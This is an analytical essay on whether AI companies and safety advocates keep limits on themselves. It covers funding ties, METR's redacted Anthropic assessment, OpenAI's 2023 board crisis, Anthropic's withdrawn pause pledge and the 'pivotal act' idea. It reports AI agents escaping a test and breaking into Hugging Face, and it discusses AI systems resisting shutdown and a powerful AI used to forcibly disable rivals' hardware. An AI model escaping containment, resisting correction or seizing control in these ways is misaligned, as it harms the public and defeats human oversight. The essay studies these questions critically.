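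In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel reads Coxon's resignation as a move by an organised movement. Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. But he points out that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken effective-altruism money. He also repeats a claim that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The claim comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel calls the exact figure gossip, since records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Coxon has told *Time* that he hopes to work on explaining the next few years of AI to the public.

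If all this is right, the popular story that Coxon suddenly became frightened while working as a programmer is wrong. That doesn't make him less sincere. Someone who worried about AI in 2022 and gave up money over it in 2026 has at least been consistent. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, which he would probably have left out if he only wanted the greatest possible effect.

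A better test of whether someone wants influence would be whether they give it up, but outsiders seldom see this happen. Jan Kulveit says his group got almost no credit for keeping quiet about ways to make language models more capable. If the group had publicized its restraint enough to earn that credit, it would have regained some of the influence it had given up.

### The record of disclosure

Safety funders and the groups they support publish a good deal about their money, in varying detail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, is among the most open. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. The listed donations from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, total almost $48 million since June 2022, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026. Readers can use these figures to argue that Epoch relies too much on one donor.

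Other groups disclose less about their funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a safety research non-profit, gives a total for 2025 and names the main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the think tank CSET. CSET is one of Open Philanthropy's large grantees, so a list of several names can suggest more independent sources of money than there are.

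The funding behind the Horizon fellowships was also public, since Open Philanthropy advertised the first places itself. Still, most people learned which congressional offices had fellows only when Politico reported it, and voters cannot learn from a bill's text who paid the people who helped draft it. Journalism has the same gap. Foundation for Freedom Online complains that philanthropic programmes subsidise reporters who cover AI risk, and that the resulting fear strengthens demands for more evaluators and regulators. A grant database does little to help readers of those articles unless the articles mention the grants. But a subsidy does not show that the donor shaped the story, and critics who say it did should be able to point to a story that the money changed.

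Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleges more specifically that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and that the same money supports both METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concludes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. That is wrong as stated, since METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment there. But a donor's large stake in a company still creates a conflict of interest for a grantee that evaluates the company, even if the grantee refuses the company's own money. The allegation of dependence is less convincing because METR has criticized Anthropic. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with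 too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

Critics who want AI stopped also use these published ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He says the movement's closeness to Anthropic makes advocates too timid, while Bass says it makes them too loud.

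### Checking the *Stanford Review*

In a *Stanford Review* article of October 2026, Justin Wang alleged a premeditated campaign for a slowdown. The article is a useful test of what disclosure allows because Wang worked largely from public pages, which readers can compare with his account.

Wang is least accurate about the open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which he describes as a call for the government to slow down automated AI development. The letter requests American support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that development deliberately. It says society "may need the option to buy time". Someone could sign it while hoping never to use that option, though many signatories surely expect to. The 1,171 names include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose company's president has given heavily to the other side. A single movement's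 plan is not the obvious explanation for a list that broad.

Wang does better on funding. He ties Encode, one of the two non-profits that helped with the letter, to EA through two of Encode's supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode's *Donate* page confirms that this fund gives it money. It also names six other funders, among them the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced technology, and the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at leading AI companies but accepts it from those companies' ordinary employees. The page doesn't list how much each funder gave. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), on the funder's own site, records a $250,000 grant for general support. Without the other amounts, a reader can't tell how much Encode depends on its EA-linked donors.

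Wang also stresses the timing. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July, and two days later the House members Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill. Anthropic ranks second among the contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first among Obernolte's. Wang takes these rankings from the campaign-finance site OpenSecrets. They combine gifts from a company's political committee with gifts from its employees, so they do not show that the company acted on a plan. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing proposal, and legislators often introduce such proposals when the news makes them topical.

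The connections are mostly real, but the plan remains unproved. To prove it, Wang would need evidence that funders do not publish, such as messages in which people agreed in advance what to do after an accident. A grant database records who paid whom and sometimes what for, but not what the parties said to each other.

The article also shows a drawback of openness. Encode's supporters were easy to find because Encode names them. A group that named nobody would have given Wang much less to write about, and might have seemed less suspect to a careless reader.

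The same standard has to apply to the movement's opponents. Some of them meet it, at least where the law requires it, and others don't. Leading the Future reports its large donors, which is how the public knows about the Brockmans and Andreessen. But Model Republic found that most of the clients who paid influencers through the marketing company Urban Legend are still unidentified. It also matters who funds the *Stanford Review* and Foundation for Freedom Online, since both treat funding as a guide to motive. If it is relevant that Moskovitz is a donor, it is also relevant when donors can't be identified. Secrecy can have innocent explanations, such as a donor's fear of harassment, and an anonymous donor can fund a sound argument. But by the arithmetic above, a group that hides its funders deserves less trust than one that lists them, whichever side it is on.

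### An inspection with most of the evidence missing

Funding disclosures show who might have an interest, and an inspection can also show what an organisation is doing. The most ambitious inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

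METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Its main public evidence is an index of test scores, which puts the rate of improvement at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could not tell whether progress had accelerated dramatically or hardly at all.

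Most of the rest of the case is not public. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its own findings depended on them, and state its broadest conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had written its own report.

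In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is deeply worried by it, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all. His inference may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some of it may be grounds for doubt rather than proof.

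Outsiders can't infer Anthropic's aims from its reason for the redactions either, because a company that sincerely feared an AI race would withhold anything that helped its rivals go faster, and so would a company that wanted to win the race. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

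The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee of Parliament (Byrne, 2026). His request could help to separate the two motives, because rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. If Anthropic's only concern is what competitors might learn, it has much less reason to refuse this request than the first one.

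Even with the redactions, the inspection gave outsiders information they could not have found alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible but still left readers with the wrong impression. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed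 the company's early warning threshold.

### Objecting without being able to refuse

A British case shows how much disclosure can achieve. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In a letter to Parliament, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) described what happened when Clifford took a job at Anthropic. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July and decided he could stay on as chair if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask how officials had assessed the conflict of interest and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage this way. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

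The officials had known for five weeks and found the arrangement acceptable. Clifford decided to give up the post four days after it became public, though he agreed to stay until 6 November, under further restrictions, while the government arranged to replace him. Publicity led to this decision without proving anything about his motives, because people could object to his holding both jobs however honourable he was.

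But Clifford left by choice. Onwurah could ask questions and publish the answers, but a chairman less bothered by criticism could have replied politely and stayed. Byrne can ask Anthropic again, but the company has already refused him once. Readers of Epoch's funding page can complain about Coefficient Giving's share, but Coefficient Giving will still decide whether to make the next grant. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. That might well work, because the company would need a legal ground to resist.

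## Whether self-imposed limits hold when they become costly

Alignment researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off even when this would stop it from reaching its goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong explained that this is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist. They also wanted a corrigible system to avoid deceiving its overseers, and to maintain its safety measures or tell someone when they break.

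The same test applies to organisations. A company founded to make AI safe will easily conclude that safety requires the company to survive. It may promise to accept limits, but the promise only matters when keeping it would harm the company.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only while it is unsure whether its plans are good. Suppose an organisation thinks its work has a 60 per cent chance of doing good, worth 100, and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm, worth −100 (the numbers are invented). Stopping is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 20 on average. Letting a board decide is worth 60 on average if the board always judges correctly, because it then stops the work only when the work does harm.

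Real boards make mistakes. If the board is wrong a fraction e of the time, letting it decide is worth 60 − 100e, which is more than 20 when e is below 40 per cent. In general, the organisation gains from deferring only if the board's error rate is lower than the organisation's own estimate of the chance that it is doing harm. An organisation that is 99 per cent sure of itself should therefore ignore any board that is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. The people most convinced that they should be the ones to build AI have the least reason to obey an off switch, so it matters a great deal whether someone else can enforce it.

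### The founders of OpenAI and the fear of a dictator

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

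That November he offered Musk a more specific limit. His plan for the bylaws is among the founders' emails that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing the company. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule.

The strain came from the price of computers. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He believed that people could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, with less than $10 billion of hardware. One of his requirements was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This is a clear example of Bostrom's instrumental goals in a human organisation, because OpenAI sought money and machines as a means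 to its final aim of making AGI safe.

A charity could not easily raise such sums, so the founders agreed to set up a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. He had told the others that his initial control would change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied in an email titled "Honest Thoughts", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They wrote that Musk claimed not to want control of the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that the founders wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he had worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating one. They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which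 Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

Like Pettit's objection to the kindly master, the objection to Musk concerned what he would be able to do, whether or not he would do it. The others rejected his terms, he resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and OpenAI lost its most important backer. OpenAI has a stake in the dispute and chose which emails to publish, but they show the disagreement clearly enough. Musk needed Sutskever's and Brockman's talents, and their refusal to work for him stopped him where no rule had.

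### The board that used its power

In 2019 OpenAI compromised by creating a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The earliest investors could make up to 100 times their stake. The non-profit's board kept control, and its directors had a duty to humanity, even at the investors' expense. OpenAI had also promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. But OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, so nobody could hold it to the promise.

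The board, by contrast, had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. McCauley had served on the board of an EA charity, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant had secured Karnofsky his earlier seat. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details (Fortune, 2023).

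The resistance began that night. Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI, and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the people who quit, Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. The crisis also put in doubt a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in which many of them expected to sell shares soon. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley had left the board.

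In their letter, OpenAI's employees complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and they cited this as proof that the board was unfit. But a board that could never accept the end of the company could not serve as an off switch, and OpenAI had advertised its board as something close to one.

The directors also made mistakes, surprising their own staff and refusing to explain themselves. It is unclear how much the dispute concerned safety. A law firm's review for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust and found no connection with the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its work. The Information reported that the investigation exonerated Altman, who resumed his board seat in March 2024. Toner, however, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information, including about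 the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, OpenAI was failing part of the corrigibility test before anyone tried to correct it, because its chief executive was deceiving its overseers.

The episode is strong evidence that a legal power to stop a company can have little effect in practice. The directors controlled a non-profit and its subsidiary, but the staff could move to Microsoft within a week and take their knowledge with them. Toner and McCauley concluded in the *Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

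Promises that nobody could enforce held up less well. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The technology site TNW recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. However, reorganising a team does not always mean abandoning its work. When the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had split up the group that assesses catastrophic risks, a spokesperson told TNW that the group still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed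 catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

OpenAI's next plan to change its structure, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees and many outsiders objected, as did the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had leverage because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The final arrangement, which took effect in October 2025, removed the cap on investors' profits, the limit they most disliked, and left the non-profit with about 26 per cent of the company. But the non-profit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model, although the committee's independence is doubtful because nearly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI made these commitments to the two states, which can take it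 to court if it breaks them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and tried a different governance structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose one director at first, rising to a majority over several years. Anthropic picked the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, RAND's Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson, who ran part of the EA movement's main umbrella organisation. The trustees choose their successors.

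A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, even though the Trust looks like a limit that others control. Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large that supermajority must be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, therefore suggested in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. The trustees did not choose their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

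Anthropic reasonably defended the arrangement as an experiment that needed room for correction. Trustees whom nobody could overrule would be a small, unelected group with great power over an important technology, and critics such as Sankar would be right to object. But OpenAI's crisis suggests that, however well the rules are drafted, trustees who replaced Anthropic's leaders against the wishes of its staff would face people with valuable shares and plenty of other job offers. No such confrontation has happened publicly, so the Trust remains untested.

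### Assurances about the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early limits were never written down as rules. At OpenAI in 2019, Dario Amodei had argued for making language models bigger as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately, to give the company time to make them safe. In a 2022 interview, he said Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art because the important safety problems appear only in such models. But he said it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations, or add to the excitement about them.

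At first Anthropic kept to its limits. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become famous. It probably lost a good deal of money and attention by waiting. Soon after, *TechCrunch* reported on a document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion from investors. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its rivals on most common tests.

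People in the safety community then argued about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said its leaders had privately assured them that it would not push the frontier, while others could find no such commitment in its publications. The dispute is a reason to discount the assurance. The assurance had brought Anthropic goodwill, recruits and perhaps investment, yet when the company's behaviour changed, nobody could cite a written commitment and demand an explanation. By February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion.

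### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more specific. Anthropic divided AI systems into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without involving a regulator or court.

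On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version no longer commits the company to pause by itself whenever its safeguards fall behind. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, Anthropic promised to consider delaying development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it would publish safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

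Anthropic said that tests had turned out to be too imprecise to show when a model crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protection against spies from a powerful state. Its main reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company, also defended the change.

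Critics answered that a promise to pause had been valuable because it applied when pausing was hard. Chris Painter of METR was sympathetic to parts of the new policy but warned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The risk reports have been somewhat useful because they gave METR something specific to criticise. But the company replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain. As in Byrne's correspondence with the company, an outsider can now find a fault but has no way to make the company act on it.

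In the same week, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused the Defense Department's demand to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, saying that it kept similar restrictions. Anthropic could have reasoned that a competitor would take the contract anyway, but it accepted the loss. So Anthropic does not always abandon its self-imposed limits under pressure. However, the limit it kept concerned what customers could do with Claude, while the one it withdrew concerned how powerful Anthropic itself could become.

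### A refusal built into the model

Anthropic has also tried to build a limit on itself into its product. In January 2026 it published what it calls Claude's constitution, a long description of the character and values it wants the model to have. Carlsmith wrote substantial parts of it. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

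The reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers to fire and officials to carry out orders, and both could refuse. If AI systems do this work instead, that check disappears unless the systems can also refuse. The constitution directs Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone gains it through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly.

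Anthropic's executives deserve some credit for writing down that Claude might need to refuse them. The clause could also help in practice, because a few insiders who wanted to misuse Claude would first have to retrain it or obtain a version without the clause, and they would probably need colleagues who might object. Outsiders can test whether the public model refuses by asking it to help with such misuse.

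But Anthropic trains Claude and can train it differently. The constitution covers the company's main public models, but specialised ones can follow other rules. It also prohibits Claude from resisting retraining or shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape, even if Claude disagrees with the decision. If Anthropic behaved outrageously, Claude would be allowed only to stop helping and become passive.

This is deliberate, because a model that resisted its developers whenever it judged them to be tyrants would be the uncontrollable system that safety advocates fear, and its judgement might be wrong. So the clause restrains Anthropic only while Anthropic leaves it in place. For the clause to be binding, someone outside the company would need to know how Anthropic trained each model and be able to forbid a change.

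### The dismissals of October 2026

People inside a company can also limit it, by objecting or by telling outsiders what they see. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

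OpenAI described the dismissals as a matter of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not publish the details.

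Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say that policies for the investigation were still developing while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to act, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's newest models to the press.

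Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

The public evidence cannot settle this. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reasons to control information about it, and safety advocates themselves have argued for strict security. The three researchers could also have broken a rule without realizing it, even if they are sincere. But OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the researchers say nobody had finished writing them. OpenAI could help resolve that conflict by publishing the relevant rules, without revealing any secrets. It had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner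 later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material.

The dismissals are evidence that the advocates differ from a power-seeking AI. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, and he and his colleagues protested in a four-page letter, as people do when others can remove them. But the dismissals are also discouraging for anyone who hoped that advocates inside a company would restrain it, because that strategy assumes they can stay once they become inconvenient.

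The letter also asks OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that their dismissal would become an excuse for giving METR less access. Altman's promise would make it easier to see inside OpenAI, but it is another limit that OpenAI sets for itself and can withdraw.

### Whether effective altruism can restrain the industry

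Some critics think the movement could not restrain AI companies even if it wanted to, because its people and money are too closely tied to those firms. Williams wants humanists, who put people's interests first, to restrain the companies instead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, treats Anthropic as essentially an EA organisation and warns that its stock-market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars.

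Torres exaggerates how far the two are the same, since Anthropic has thousands of employees with varied beliefs. But the financial concern is sound. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and much of it may go to groups that study AI risk. If donors who made their money at Anthropic preferred funding research that helps the company act responsibly over campaigns to shut it down, the research groups would grow and the campaign groups would shrink, although every donor might be sincere. A drug company that funded the institute reviewing its medicines would create a similar problem, even if the medicines were good and the reviewers honest.

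METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that this has not happened yet, and governments and other foundations also fund safety work. If the worry about the future is right, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly over the next few years than groups whose work informs the companies' voluntary policies.

If the safety movement cut its ties to AI companies, it might see only what they make public. METR learned what it did about Anthropic because the company let it in. But access that depends on a company's goodwill gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending it. A legal right to inspect would remove that reason, no matter who paid the inspector.

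### Empty promises or unbound rivals

A cynic can read this history as proof that self-imposed limits are meaningless. OpenAI's profit caps and computing pledge are gone, its board lost when it tried to use its authority, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The companies say each limit would have given the lead to competitors that had accepted none.

The off-switch example shows why the second explanation is tempting. Suppose a somewhat reckless rival would take the organisation's place if it stopped, so that stopping is worth −50 instead of 0. With the other numbers unchanged, the organisation should now defer only to a board that errs less than about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before. If the rival would do as much harm as the organisation could at its worst, stopping is worth −100, and the organisation gains nothing by deferring even to a board that never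 errs. An organisation that believes everyone else is at least as dangerous as itself would therefore see no reason to let anyone switch it off, whether or not the belief is true.

Competition mattered in most of these cases. Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused, and OpenAI's board failed partly because a richer company was ready to hire the staff. Anthropic did keep a limit when that meant losing only a customer. It has also asked for rules that would bind both itself and its rivals, which would be odd if it had never meant to accept any. Competition explains OpenAI's conduct less well. A company that blames unbound rivals for its broken promises should want rules that bind them, but OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future.

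But competition cannot excuse making the promises, because everyone involved knew about rivals from the start. Altman proposed OpenAI because of Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do better than it had. Each new organisation offered its good intentions as protection against the previous one, then became a competitor that made restraint harder for the others. In 2023 Anthropic could have made a less impressive but more honest promise to pause only if other leading developers did the same.

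Alignment researchers would not accept the companies' explanation from an AI system. A system that agreed to shut down only after every other system had would fail their test, however good its reasons. The cynic is therefore right that a promise offers little protection when the stakes are highest if whoever made it can withdraw it. The companies may still be right about why they withdrew theirs.

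Organisations have an advantage over AI systems because the law can bind them all at once, though so far it has done so only lightly. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a company that finds its framework too demanding may rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

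## Who would hold the power that safety policies create

A group can use the influence it gains to give authority to somebody else. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to influence the American government, but the government would have run any slowdown. The founder of an AI company, by contrast, keeps whatever authority she gains. So critics who know how much influence safety advocates have still need to ask who would be in charge if the advocates' policies were adopted.

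### The pivotal act

The hardest case for the advocates is the pivotal act, a single action that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People usually imagine a small team carrying it out with a powerful AI of its own. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2000. His best-known example is an AI that melts all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems. He has said this plan would not work, and he offers it to illustrate how drastic the action might have to be.

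The reasoning starts from a fear that one careful team is not enough. If that team builds a safe AI and uses it only to cure diseases, a careless team could still build an unsafe one a year later that kills everyone. Someone therefore has to stop the careless team, and the careful team may be the only one able to.

In the discussion under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, readers argued over whether MIRI had planned to take over the world. One called that grossly inaccurate, because MIRI wanted an AI only just powerful enough to prevent a worse one. Someone replied that any such plan is an extreme grab for power by normal standards. It would begin with something like terrorism, since private citizens may not destroy other people's computers, and it might then turn into insurrection, because the government would surely try to make the team hand over its AI. Having enough force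 to defy every government in the world is only slightly short of taking over the world.

Oliver Habryka replied that it matters who would act. He argued that MIRI would not become noticeably more powerful by asking the US government, or an AI company it does not run, to use AI to stop dangerous projects. In his view, MIRI would be grabbing power only if it planned to deploy the system itself, and he had mostly seen MIRI discuss what somebody with an advanced model ought to do.

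By other accounts, MIRI talked openly around 2004 about building and deploying the AI itself, and only gradually moved to talking about what others could do. One commenter suspected that MIRI would still build and deploy it, or choose a few trusted people to do so, if it got the chance, because Yudkowsky considered governments incompetent and AI companies reckless. A defender compared this to predicting a president's conduct from her high-school essays. Another reader distinguished being able to rule the world from actually doing so, and said most people who hear "take over the world" picture someone replacing governments and making all the laws, whereas MIRI wanted to enforce one prohibition.

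Ngo thought this debate missed his point. MIRI was trying to gain a great deal of power and said it would use that power properly, to prevent a catastrophe and not to replace governments. He said such assurances do little to reduce resistance, since outsiders cannot check them. He also said the kind of power MIRI sought had been too strange to provoke much resistance beyond accusations that MIRI was a cult.

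Ngo is probably right about how outsiders react, but Habryka's distinction still matters for judging the danger. A government can refuse a request, as Trump refused to slow AI down, but nobody can refuse a pivotal act. The distinction is weaker when the request goes to a company, because a company has no more right than MIRI to destroy its competitors' chips. Outsiders cannot see what MIRI would do with a superintelligence, but they can read a proposed law to find out whom it puts in charge.

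### Critch's case against the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had once worked at MIRI, attacked the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two years before Ngo. He reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company to build safe AI should shut down all the others by force. His examples of force include hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, machine-written media campaigns and plain threats. He agrees that AI could cause extinction and that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but he doesn't think an AI company should do it.

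His main argument is that a company does harm merely by intending the act, in the years before it carries it out. It has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they will cooperate badly with other institutions. As the company grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. Employees who leave will tell competitors about the plan. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, the competitors will race harder and take more risks. If the company does get its powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

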